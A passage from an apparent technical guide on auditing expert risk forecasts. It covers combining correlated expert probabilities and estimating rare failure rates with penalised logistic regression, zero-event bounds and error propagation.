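Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar work with a threshold of zero, which means a base rate of one half. A base rate of 1% requires a threshold t of 2.33. An expert who has seen a sum of Xᵢ then reports

pᵢ = Φ((Xᵢ − t) / √(1 − δᵢ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now let N experts each see a share δ, and let every pair have a fraction λ of that share in common. If X̄ is the average of their sums, the best forecast that anyone can make from their N forecasts is

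p = Φ((kX̄ − t) / √(1 − kδ)), where k = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The number k acts as the effective number of experts. If ten experts each see a tenth of the pool and all say 4%, the results are

| Overlap between experts (λ) | Effective number (k) | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 4% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 11% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 53% |

If each expert sees only a hundredth of the pool, the last two figures are 10% and 40%, so the overlap matters more than the amount of evidence. Adding experts helps little, because k cannot exceed 1/λ. With an overlap of 50%, a thousand experts count for less than two independent ones.

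The 53% in the last row is also unlikely to arise, because experts with an overlap of only 20% would usually give different answers, typically between about 2% and 7% here. With an overlap of 90%, the typical range is 3.2% to 5%. Close agreement is therefore a sign of shared evidence. Satopää and colleagues use this to estimate λ from forecasts of a single event. Ten identical forecasts would lead to an estimate of complete overlap and a combined probability of 4%.

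In a test on 123 geopolitical questions answered by 44 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in a forecasting tournament, the method had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the simple average and 0.128 for the average in log-odds. The paper also reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, and attributes this to how much the members know and share.

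### When sharing evidence reverses the push

In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) show why separate evidence justifies a more extreme forecast and why shared evidence may not. In their example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Before seeing any loans, everyone considers all default rates equally likely (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1), so the starting probability is 1/2. Each past loan is a Bernoulli observation, either a default or not. After d defaults in n loans, the probability that the next loan defaults is (1 + d)/(2 + n).

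Each expert sees two loans, and the first expert sees two defaults and says 3/4. If the experts saw different loans, the decision maker can work out the counts from the forecasts and pool all four loans. If they have one loan in common, there are only three loans to pool:

| Second expert's forecast | Average | Combined, four separate loans | Combined, one loan shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
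| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

When the experts have seen separate loans, the combined forecast is further from 1/2 than the average is. Each expert's forecast includes the starting probability, so the average gives it too much weight relative to the pooled evidence. Sharing a loan narrows this gap in the first row. In the second row, it puts the combined forecast closer to 1/2 than the average is. The first expert in that row saw only defaults, so the shared loan must be a default. Together, the experts have seen two defaults in three loans, but the average counts the shared default twice.

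The reversal can be much larger for rare events. Let the model's 1% carry the weight of one failure in 100 deployment-years. An expert who has seen five failures in another 50 deployment-years will say (1 + 5)/(100 + 50), or 4%. Ten experts who all say 4% may have seen very different things:

| What each expert saw | Pooled evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same 50 deployment-years | 5 failures in 50 | 4% |
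| 50 separate deployment-years | 50 failures in 500 | 8.5% |
| 40 in common and 10 of their own | 5 failures in 140 | 2.5% |

In the last row, the forecasts show that each expert saw five failures, but not whether those failures were in the common record or the expert's own. By far the most likely explanation for ten identical counts is that all five were in the common record. If so, the experts' own records together contain 100 deployment-years without a failure, and each expert saw only a tenth of them. So when all ten experts give 4%, their combined evidence supports an estimate of only 2.5%.

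The second row reaches 8.5%, whereas ten Gaussian experts with little overlap can reach 53%, because the two cases involve different kinds of evidence. Records of other deployments show a failure rate, and an expert who knows that the rate is exactly 10% would still give the next deployment a 10% chance of failing. Evidence about this deployment's own condition can in principle make failure almost certain. An auditor should find out which kind of evidence the experts have.

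Many extremizing formulas push forecasts away from 50%, which is the wrong direction here. One common formula multiplies the average log-odds by a constant, and a constant of 1.5 would turn a unanimous 4% into 0.8%, below the model's estimate. Lichtendahl and colleagues instead define extremizing as moving away from the base rate. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a 40% forecast is more extreme than a 30% forecast.

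They also combined three machine-learning models on about a million home loans, and three on about 73,000 used cars. The models in each set were trained on the same data. The best combination was more extreme than the average about 80% of the time, and less extreme otherwise. It predicted only slightly better than the best single model.

### Why experts' judgments are correlated

Experts can agree without sharing any evidence beyond the cues, or even without using the same cues. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between two judges with five factors. Two describe the environment. These are the number of cues and the correlation between them, which they find to be central. The other three are how far the judges differentiate between cues, the weights they attach to them, and how unreliable the judges are.

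The lens model equation gives the correlation between two experts' judgments when the second expert's judgments take the place of the outcomes. Suppose one expert relies on near misses and the other on customer complaints, the two cues correlate at 0.9, and both experts have a consistency of 0.8. If their remainders are unrelated, their judgments correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.58.

The auditor should look at the correlation between the experts' remainders, which excludes agreement that comes from weighing recorded cues. Computing it requires many cases, but the auditor doesn't need to know how they turned out. A high correlation shows that the experts share something outside their weighted sums, which could be a report they all read, a rule about unusual combinations of cues, or a false rumour.

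### Separating bias, information and noise

The partial information framework assumes calibrated experts. The bias-information-noise (BIN) model of Satopää and colleagues drops that assumption and uses outcomes to estimate how far a group of forecasters departs from it. As in the Gaussian version, an event happens if the sum of all relevant evidence, Z*, is positive. A forecaster acts on a personal reading of the evidence, Z, and the model defines

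- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z*).

The forecaster then states a probability of Φ(Z / √(1 − information)).

The model assumes that Z and Z* are normally distributed, that forecasters in a group are interchangeable, and that events are independent and have the same base rate. It also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without this last assumption, the model could not separate the three quantities, because forecasters who knew about their noise would moderate their forecasts, which would then look exactly like those of noise-free forecasters with less information.

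Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the same forecasting tournament, using between 87 and 191 questions per comparison. They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Untrained forecasters had a bias of 0.46, so they acted as if such changes happened about 33% of the time, when the model's estimate was 19%. Any panel drawn from these forecasters would have overestimated together. Training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all improved accuracy, and in the model, most of each improvement came from lower noise.

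Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging ten experts' estimates therefore removes inconsistency well but does little to pool their private information.

BIN also estimates how strongly forecasters in a group depend on each other. This dependence may come from shared relevant signals, shared irrelevant ones, or both, according to the software guide on CRAN, the archive for the statistical language R. Only the information term, which the model estimates from outcomes, shows whether a group's forecasts track what happens.

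Turtel and colleagues used BIN to compare versions of a language model that they had trained to forecast with different scoring rules as rewards. The versions trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores had almost the same Brier score, 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. BIN attributed the improvements to different causes, shown here as percentages of the untrained model's score:

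| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Logarithmic score | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The difference in information and noise persisted across three repeats of the training with each reward. The study covered only one base model and one set of news questions, so other models may respond differently.

In the same experiment, taking the median of five answers to each question improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788. But all five answers came from the same model using the same news summaries, so their agreement doesn't show that they rest on independent evidence, and ten such answers are more like repeated answers from one expert than a panel of ten.

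### Asking experts to predict each other

An auditor can learn about overlap by asking each expert to predict the others' estimates. An expert whose 4% comes from a widely read report should expect the others to say 4% too. An expert who has found evidence the others lack should expect them to stay close to the model's 1%. In the Gaussian example, an expert with a 50% overlap would expect the others to average 2.2%, and one with a 20% overlap would expect 1.4%. If each expert expects 2.2% and all ten then say 4%, the agreement is surprising and supports a higher combined estimate.

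McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, use this kind of surprise to find cases where the majority is wrong. In their example, states A and B are equally likely, and each person receives a signal pointing to one of them. The signal for A reaches 80% of people if A is true, but also 70% if B is true. Anyone who receives it should therefore give A a probability of 53% and vote for A. If B is true, 70% of people will vote for the wrong answer.

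Comparing the votes with people's predictions of them exposes the mistake. People know how common the signal for A is, so they expect about 75% of votes to go to A. A gets 80% if A is true and 70% if B is true, so the correct answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. McCoy and Prelec build this into a statistical model that allows for noisy answers and needs no past outcomes. It performed well against other methods in seven studies, on topics ranging from art prices to skin lesions.

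People's predictions of others' views depend heavily on their own. In one study that McCoy and Prelec describe, researchers asked students to wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus. Those who agreed expected 61% of other students to agree, and those who refused expected 30%. Some of this is rational, because one's own choice is evidence about other people's. But an expert who relies too much on their own view when predicting others' will make private evidence look shared. Underestimating how many others share one's view is more dangerous for an audit. If ten experts make the same error and each thinks it is a personal insight, their predictions of each other will make the error look like ten independent discoveries.

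### Does consensus prove private information?

When several experts disagree with a model, the common argument that so many could hardly all be wrong depends on their having checked separately. Suppose ten experts all say that the safeguards team has left. If each checked separately and is right 80% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that the team has left by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If all ten relied on one article that is right 80% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4.

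An auditor rarely knows which of these happened, and even a small chance of a common source removes most of the difference between them. With a 10% chance that all ten experts relied on one article, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 9. With a 1% chance, it multiplies them by only 57. If the report is false, a common source is by far the most likely reason for ten experts to repeat it.

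Similar training can produce the same pattern even when the experts haven't read the same material. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that experts often use similar models or have similar training. Ten engineers who learned that a certain combination of features is dangerous will all give higher probabilities than the model when they see it. Their remainders will all be high too, unless the policy models include that combination.

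The auditor can rule out some of these explanations by collecting estimates before the experts talk to each other and asking each expert for their sources. If seven of the ten cite the same report, the auditor can add its content to the list of cues and refit the models. Any remaining agreement is harder to attribute to shared sources, but the experts may still be making the same mistake.

An auditor can tell shared knowledge from a shared error only by checking past outcomes, using the tests in the previous section. A panel makes those tests more sensitive. In the earlier example, noise made up half the variance of one expert's remainders, so c was about 0.5. If ten experts share the other half, which is stable and fully justified, and their noise is independent, averaging their remainders raises c to about 0.9. If the stable half is instead a shared error unrelated to failures, c stays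 near zero however many experts the auditor adds.

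## What a handful of events can tell a model

The outcome model and the tests for private information both depend on past failures, and a record of thousands of deployment-years may contain only a few of them.

### Why failures matter more than cases

Williams (2018), in *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, quotes the statistician Paul Allison, who says the problem is a small number of events, not their rarity. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are worryingly few, but 200 in 10,000 may be enough, even though events make up 2% of cases in both samples. With only 20 events, even a sample of 100,000 cases may leave substantial bias.

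A regression estimates a cue's weight by comparing how common the cue is among failures and among successes. Suppose half of all deployments have the cue, and the record contains 20 failures and 1,980 successes. The standard error of the cue's share is about one percentage point among the successes and 11 points among the failures. Another 2,000 successes would hardly improve the comparison. Wang (2020) proved more generally, in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, that when events are rare, the variance of the estimated weights is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the number of cases.

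An auditor can therefore leave out most of the successes. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which recorded a war. They say researchers could drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with little effect on the conclusions, and that there is seldom a reason to collect more than two to five times as many non-events as events. Using four successes per failure instead of all of them raises the variance of the weights by about 25% when the cues are weak, according to Wang's formulas. The auditor could study 20 failures and 80 randomly chosen successes, and use the time saved to record better cues.

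The auditor then corrects the starting level, because failures make up 20% of the sample but only 1% of all cases. If τ is the true share of failures and ȳ is the share in the sample, the auditor subtracts ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))], which is 3.21 here, and leaves the cue weights unchanged.

### Bias is the smaller problem

King and Zeng warn that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. For a simple model with one cue, they give a rough approximation of the bias in the starting level:

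bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

where n is the number of cases and π the share of events. The bias is negative whenever π is below one half. It arises because log-odds fall faster when the count is too low than they rise when it is too high. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 deployments might contain seven failures or 13. The average of those two rates is exactly 1%, but the average of their log-odds is 0.05 below the log-odds of 1%.

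The standard error of the starting level, for a model without cues, is about 1/√(nπ(1 − π)). At an observed rate of 1%, the figures are:

| Failures | Cases | Bias | Standard error | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.25% to 3.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.54% to 1.8% |
| 20 | 2,000 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.65% to 1.5% |

Bias accounts for about 11% of the mean squared error with two failures and 2% with ten. The rest is variance, which no bias correction can remove. With two failures, the model's range almost reaches the expert's 4%, so the gap between the model's 1% and the expert's 4% could come largely from chance in the model's data.

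Cue weights have their own bias, away from zero. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated two cues that each doubled the odds. Ordinary logistic regression overstated the weight by 8.4% on average with six to ten events per cue, and by 2.9% with 20 to 30. The title refers to a popular rule that a model needs ten events per cue. Three earlier simulation studies had reached conflicting conclusions about the rule, and van Smeden and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to how each study handled datasets in which the fit had failed.

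### When a cue separates the failures

The usual cause of such a breakdown is separation, meaning that a cue, or a weighted sum of cues, perfectly predicts one of the outcomes. Suppose 250 of 500 deployments can move money, and all five failures happened among those 250. The fit keeps improving as the estimated risk for the other 250 approaches zero. Log-odds have no finite value at zero risk, so the best weight on moving money is infinite, and the software stops at some large number that depends on its settings.

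*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example of this output from a survey of visits to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited. The fitted weight on paying was 15.98, which multiplies the odds of a visit by almost nine million, and its standard error was 603. The p-value was 0.98, so an analyst might discard payment as irrelevant even though it predicted a visit perfectly.

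With few failures, separation often happens by chance. If half of all deployments have a feature that makes no difference to risk, the probability that five failures all fall on the same side of it is 6%. With ten such independent features, the probability that all five failures fall on the same side of at least one is 48%. An irrelevant feature present in a tenth of deployments has a 59% chance of being absent from all five failures. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) accordingly treats separation as random variation in the data rather than as evidence that a feature determines the outcome.

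Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, simulated how often ordinary logistic regression becomes unstable. Unstable fits included those to samples with no events, those that did not converge and those with extreme weights.

| Average number of events | Unstable fits, 3 cues | Unstable fits, 20 cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | not simulated |
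| 2.5 | 33% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 9% | 96% |
| 10 | 2% | 80% |
| 20 | 0% | not simulated |

With 50 cues and up to ten events, every fit was unstable. Chang found the same pattern in real data from a large health insurance experiment, where 1.5% of participants rated their health as poor. In random subsamples with about seven such people, a model with six cues was unstable 30% of the time. Adding squares and products of those cues, for a total of 27 terms, made it unstable every time. An auditor who adds interactions to the outcome model to avoid mistaking an expert's rule for private information can easily make the model unstable in the same way.

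### Firth's penalty and its side effect

The statistician David Firth proposed a remedy in 1993. Ordinary fitting chooses the weights that maximize the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed outcomes. Firth's method adds to this half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. The added term is largest when all the probabilities are one half, so it keeps the fitted probabilities from reaching zero or one.

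For a single yes-or-no cue, Firth's method amounts to adding half a case to each of the four combinations of cue and outcome. In the example with five failures, this gives 5.5 failures in 251 cases, or 2.2%, for deployments that can move money and 0.5 in 251, or 0.2%, for the others. The weight on moving money becomes 2.42 instead of infinite. In van Smeden and colleagues' simulations with six to ten events per cue, the method cut the average bias in the weight from 8.4% to 0.4%.

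But the average estimated risk in the example has risen from 1% to 1.2%. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, explain why. The method in effect adds imaginary cases, half of which are failures, and when real failures are rare this raises the overall rate. A model with p cues gains (p + 1)/2 imaginary failures and as many imaginary successes. If the real data have k failures in N cases, the average estimate is very roughly

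(k + (p + 1)/2) / (N + p + 1).

With three cues and 20 failures in 2,000 cases, the estimated failure rate is 1.10% instead of 1%. With five failures in 500 cases, it is 1.39%. The overstatement is greatest with few failures and many cues, which is when an auditor most needs the method.

### Two corrections: FLIC and FLAC

Puhr and colleagues propose two ways to bring the average estimate back to the observed rate. The first, FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction), keeps Firth's cue weights and re-estimates only the starting level. In the example, the estimates become 1.83% for deployments that can move money and 0.17% for the others.

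The second, FLAC (Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate), keeps the imaginary cases in the data but adds a cue that marks them as imaginary. An ordinary regression on the enlarged data then attributes their high failure rate to that cue rather than to the starting level. The cue is set to zero for real cases, so it adds nothing to their estimates. Unlike FLIC, FLAC also changes the other weights somewhat.

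Puhr and colleagues illustrate the methods with 100 cases without a risk factor, five of which had the event, and five cases with it, one of which had the event:

| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

They then compared the methods in 45 simulated settings with ten cues and 1,000 datasets each. Firth's method overstated the average risk by up to 19.4%. FLIC and FLAC removed this error and reduced the root mean squared error of the individual estimates by up to 16.2% and 23.4%, respectively, compared with Firth's method.

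King and Zeng's preferred method performed worse. They argue for averaging an estimated probability over the uncertainty in the weights, which raises small probabilities further. With two failures in 200 cases and no cues, Firth's method gives 1.24% and theirs about 1.49%. In their own simulations with one strong cue, the averaging reduced the error. In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, the method had exactly twice the bias of Firth's and gave nearly the worst estimates of all. They conclude that the ranking of King and Zeng's variants depends on the setting, but FLIC and FLAC beat those variants in every rare-event setting tested.

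Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, had the smallest error in 44 of the 45 settings. But it pulls the weights towards zero, so it overstates low risks and understates high ones. In an audit, the shrunken weights would make the expert seem to overreact to every cue. The usual confidence intervals for ridge regression are also unreliable. Ridge regression may not solve the problem of separation either. Analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty by testing predictions. Šinkovec and colleagues show that with separated data this can lead them to choose no penalty, because the predictions already look perfect.

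FLAC, which Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer, is therefore a reasonable default for an audit. FLIC is simpler, and *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) adopts it for trials in which separation prevents the ordinary fit. There is little evidence for either method when there are only five failures. Puhr and colleagues simulated only settings with more than 20 expected events, and they excluded the few datasets with separation. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* advises caution even when Firth's method is used with a single cue, if there are fewer than ten events and the cue is present in under a tenth of the cases.

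### When nothing has failed yet

If a system has run for n years without a failure, no regression can estimate what causes failures, but the record still limits how high the rate can be. With a constant yearly chance p, the probability of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. The exact upper bound on the annual probability is 26% after ten years without an event and 3% after 100. Ruling out the expert's 4% takes 74 years without an event, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

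The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and if an auditor used 26% as the model's figure after ten years without an event, an expert who said 4% would look complacent. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, which is 4% after ten years. They derive it by minimising the largest expected error.

A Bayesian estimate requires a prior, a distribution that describes what the auditor believed about the rate before seeing the record. A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* acts like an earlier record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* years. After *n* years without a failure, the estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

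| Prior | After 10 quiet years | After 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Like 1 failure in 100 years | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Like 4 failures in 100 years | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The first two priors are standard choices when someone claims no prior knowledge, but one gives an estimate almost twice as high as the other's. (The Jeffreys prior is also the source of Firth's penalty.) Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes of a rare event. They recommend using real prior knowledge instead.

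In one example, doctors gave a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the upper bound to 0.11% and gives a best estimate of 0.022%. That estimate is only a seventh of the old agent's rate because the prior carries no more weight than data from 28 patients. A prior with the weight of 5,000 patients would have kept the estimate near 0.15%.

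Using the upper bound to be cautious can also backfire, because a high estimate of one risk can produce a low estimate of a more important one. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the false-positive rate, and using that bound as the rate gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the average rate under an informed prior instead gives a 5.3% chance.

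If an informed prior comes from the expert whose estimate is being audited, the model's estimate will tend to match the expert's whether or not the expert is right. The auditor should take the prior from someone else or from the record of similar systems, and report the result under more than one prior.

### How many failures reveal private information

The test for private information is whether c, the coefficient on the expert's remainder in the combination formula, is above zero. To calculate how many failures the test needs, suppose the remainders are normally distributed with standard deviation s and are independent of the cues. If failures are rare and each unit of remainder adds c to the log-odds of failure, the remainders of failed deployments have the same spread as the others but an average higher by c × s². The auditor can therefore estimate c by dividing the observed difference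 in averages by s².

Because successes are plentiful, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the average over the E failures, which has a standard error of s/√E. Dividing by s² gives

standard error of c ≈ 1/(s√E).

Wang's theorem leads to the same result. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, c must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

E ≈ (2.8 / (c × s))².

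If the remainders are fully justified (c = 1) and s = 0.5, the auditor needs about 31 failures. At a base rate of 1%, collecting them would take about 3,100 deployment-years. Halving either c or s raises the requirement to about 125 failures.

Noise in the expert's answers raises the number of failures the test needs. In the earlier example, the remainders had a variance of 0.36, half of it noise. If the stable half is fully justified, c is 0.5 and s is 0.6, and the test needs about 87 failures. If the expert judges every case four times and the auditor averages the answers, c rises to 0.8, s falls to 0.47, and the test needs only about 54. Repeating the questions is probably much easier than waiting for 33 more failures.

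With the 20 failures in the running example, a single set of answers would give only a 27% chance of detecting this expert's knowledge. A significant result would also overstate c, because the estimate would have to exceed 0.73 when the true value is 0.5. An auditor with few failures should therefore report the whole confidence interval for c. The calculation is a large-sample approximation, and with many cues the real requirement is probably higher.

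### From small losses to large ones

Small failures are more common than large ones, so an auditor may try to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the sizes of lesser losses. The usual method assumes that the probability of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size:

P(loss > x) = P(loss > u) × (x/u)^(−α)

Here u is a threshold above which the record has plenty of losses, and the exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

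Suppose the record contains 100 losses above $100,000 in 2,000 deployment-years, a rate of 5% a year. The auditor wants to estimate the chance of a loss above $100 million, which is 1,000 times that threshold. With an exponent of 1, the yearly chance is 5% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. With an exponent of 1.2, it is about 1 in 80,000.

The data are barely enough to distinguish these exponents. The standard error of a fitted exponent is about α divided by the square root of the number of losses, or 0.1 here, so the two values are two standard errors apart. Extrapolation multiplies this error by the logarithm of x/u, which is 6.9, so the catastrophe's estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.69. With 20 losses instead of 100, that standard error would be 1.54, more than the gap between the expert and the model.

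Incomplete records also shift the estimate. If the true exponent is 1 but half the losses below $1 million go unreported, the fitted exponent falls to about 0.83. The estimated chance of a $100 million loss then rises to about 1 in 11,000, even though the auditor has seen fewer losses.

These calculations also assume that the same power law holds for even the largest losses. With an exponent of 1, the largest of 100 losses would typically be around $14 million, so the record provides almost no evidence about losses seven times larger. A cap on transfers might make such losses impossible, or a fault that spreads to every customer at once might make them far more likely than the small losses suggest. An expert who understands the system may know which of these applies.

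## How uncertain weights distort the split

The split in the running example takes the outcome model's 1% as given. That figure depends on weights fitted to a few failures, and different failures would have produced different weights. The resulting error carries over into the split and can make an expert who knows nothing beyond the recorded cues look well informed.

### Error bars for the outcome model

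Write the deployment's cues as a list x, with a 1 at the front for the starting level. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the fitted weights, which most regression software can print. It holds the squared standard error of each weight and the covariance of each pair. The variance of the model's log-odds for this deployment is

x′Σx = sum of xᵢ · xⱼ · cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all i and j.

The sum is easiest to follow when the auditor measures each cue from its average and the cues are uncorrelated, because the covariances are then zero. Suppose the record contains only five failures. Half of all deployments lack human approval, half can move money, and near misses average three with a variance of five. The variance of each weight is then roughly 1 divided by the number of failures times the cue's variance.

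| Source | Variance of weight | Distance from average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.20 | | 0.20 |
| No human approval | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Can move money | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Near misses | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 0.64 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. A 95% interval extends 1.57 on either side of the model's log-odds, so the interval around its 1% estimate runs from 0.2% to 4.6%, which includes the expert's 4%. With 20 failures, the standard error would be 0.4 and the interval would run from 0.5% to 2.2%.

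The variance of the model's estimate grows with the square of each input's distance from average, so the model is least precise about unusual deployments. With 12 near misses instead of four, the near-miss contribution to the variance rises from 0.04 to 3.24, and the standard error rises from 0.8 to almost 2.

Uncertainty also affects which single number should represent the model. King and Zeng approximate the effect of averaging over uncertain weights by adding (0.5 − p) · p · (1 − p) · x′Σx to the estimated probability p. Here that raises the estimate from 1% to 1.3%. They also show that subtracting the same term makes the estimate approximately unbiased, which would give 0.7%. They usually prefer adding it because that gives a smaller squared error. The gap between the expert and the model is 1.14 at 1.3% and 1.79 at 0.7%. An auditor can avoid the choice by using the fitted log-odds to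 split the gap and reporting the interval.

### Error bars for the split

The shared-information part is the policy model's log-odds minus the outcome model's, so it includes the outcome model's error and becomes 0.93 ± 1.57. The expert's usual weights might therefore give odds anywhere from just over half to 12 times the true odds for this deployment. The largest line in the cue-by-cue breakdown, 0.80 for near misses, has a standard error of 0.8.

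The remainder of 0.49 is the expert's log-odds minus the policy model's. This calculation doesn't use the outcome model, so the remainder would be the same even if the record contained no failures.

The remainder depends on the policy model, which has its own errors. If the model's estimate is 0.2 too low, the shared-information part is 0.2 too small and the remainder is 0.2 too large, so their total stays the same.

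Suppose the auditor fitted the policy model's four coefficients to 40 judged cases, and the expert's remainders have a variance of 0.36, as before. The average leverage is 0.1, so the policy model's estimate for a typical deployment has a variance of 0.036 and a standard error of 0.19. The expert's four repeated answers about this deployment left a stable remainder of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.16. Adding the policy model's error raises that standard error to 0.25.

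| Part of the gap | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 0.93 | 0.82 | −0.68 to 2.54 |
| Stable remainder | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.14 to 0.84 |
| Noise in the first answer | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| Whole gap | 1.42 | 0.80 | −0.15 to 2.99 |

The stable remainder is now 1.4 standard errors from zero, down from just over two before the auditor allowed for the policy model. None of the four intervals excludes zero, and all are slightly too narrow because four answers give only a rough estimate of the expert's noise.

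### How wrong weights imitate private information

Suppose two uncorrelated cues, each with a standard deviation of 1, determine the risk of failure, and each has a true weight of 1. The expert uses only these cues and weighs them correctly. The auditor's model, fitted to an earlier record, gives them weights of 1.6 and 0.4. If that record contained five failures, each weight has a standard error of about 0.45, so errors of 0.6 are not unusual.

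One deployment has cue values of 0.5 and 0, and another has values of 0 and 2. The model's score, meaning its weighted sum of the cues, is 0.8 for both. With the true weights, the sums are 0.5 and 2, so the second deployment's odds of failure are 4.5 times as high. The expert correctly rates it as riskier. An auditor who compares deployments with equal scores will find that the expert's forecasts still predict failures, and will wrongly report that the expert has private information.

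To see how large the effect is, let T = x₁ + x₂ be the true sum and S = 1.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ the score. T has a variance of 2, S has a variance of 1.6² + 0.4² = 2.72, and their covariance is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. Among deployments with the same score, the variance of the true sum is

var(T | S) = 2 − 2²/2.72 = 0.53,

for a standard deviation of 0.73. The expert's log-odds follow T exactly. If the auditor predicts failures from the score and the expert's forecast together, the coefficient on the score therefore tends to 0 and the coefficient on the forecast to 1. An expert with fully justified private information would also get a coefficient of 1. By the formula in the previous section, a test with 15 failures has an 80% chance of producing this false finding, and a test with 31 failures has a 98% chance.

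An expert can get a positive coefficient without good weights. An expert who looked only at the second cue would forecast worse than the model, since that forecast correlates 0.71 with the true sum, compared with 0.86 for the model's. But because T = 0.625S + 0.75x₂, the expert's forecast would still get a coefficient of 0.75.

The problem grows with the number of cues. Suppose the auditor fits p uncorrelated cues to E failures and tests the expert on E′ other failures. An expert who has the true weights and no private information will typically score about √((p − 1) · E′/E) standard errors above zero. With ten cues and the same number of failures in each set, that is about three standard errors, whether the number is 50 or 500.

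### Conditioning on the cues instead of the score

Alur and colleagues' test avoids this false positive if the auditor matches deployments on their cues instead of their scores. In the two-cue example, the expert gives the same forecast to any two deployments with the same cues, so comparing them can't favour the expert.

The regression version puts the cues and the forecast into one model and estimates all the coefficients together:

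log-odds of failure = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c × (expert's log-odds)

The cues can now take whatever weights fit best, so the expert gets no credit for correcting the old weights. If the expert's answers contain noise, c tends to zero. Without noise, the forecast is an exact weighted sum of the cues and the software can't estimate c. Replacing the forecast with the expert's remainder gives the same c, because the two differ only by a weighted sum of the cues.

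Conditioning on the cues reduces statistical power, because the test can use only the variation in the forecasts that the cues don't explain. If the expert's consistency is 0.8, the cues explain 64% of the variation in the forecasts, and detecting a given c from the remaining 36% takes 2.8 times as many failures as detecting it from all the variation. Cases that match closely on many cues are also harder to find than cases that match closely on one score. If a regression leaves out a rule about combinations of cues, the expert's use of that rule can still look like private information.

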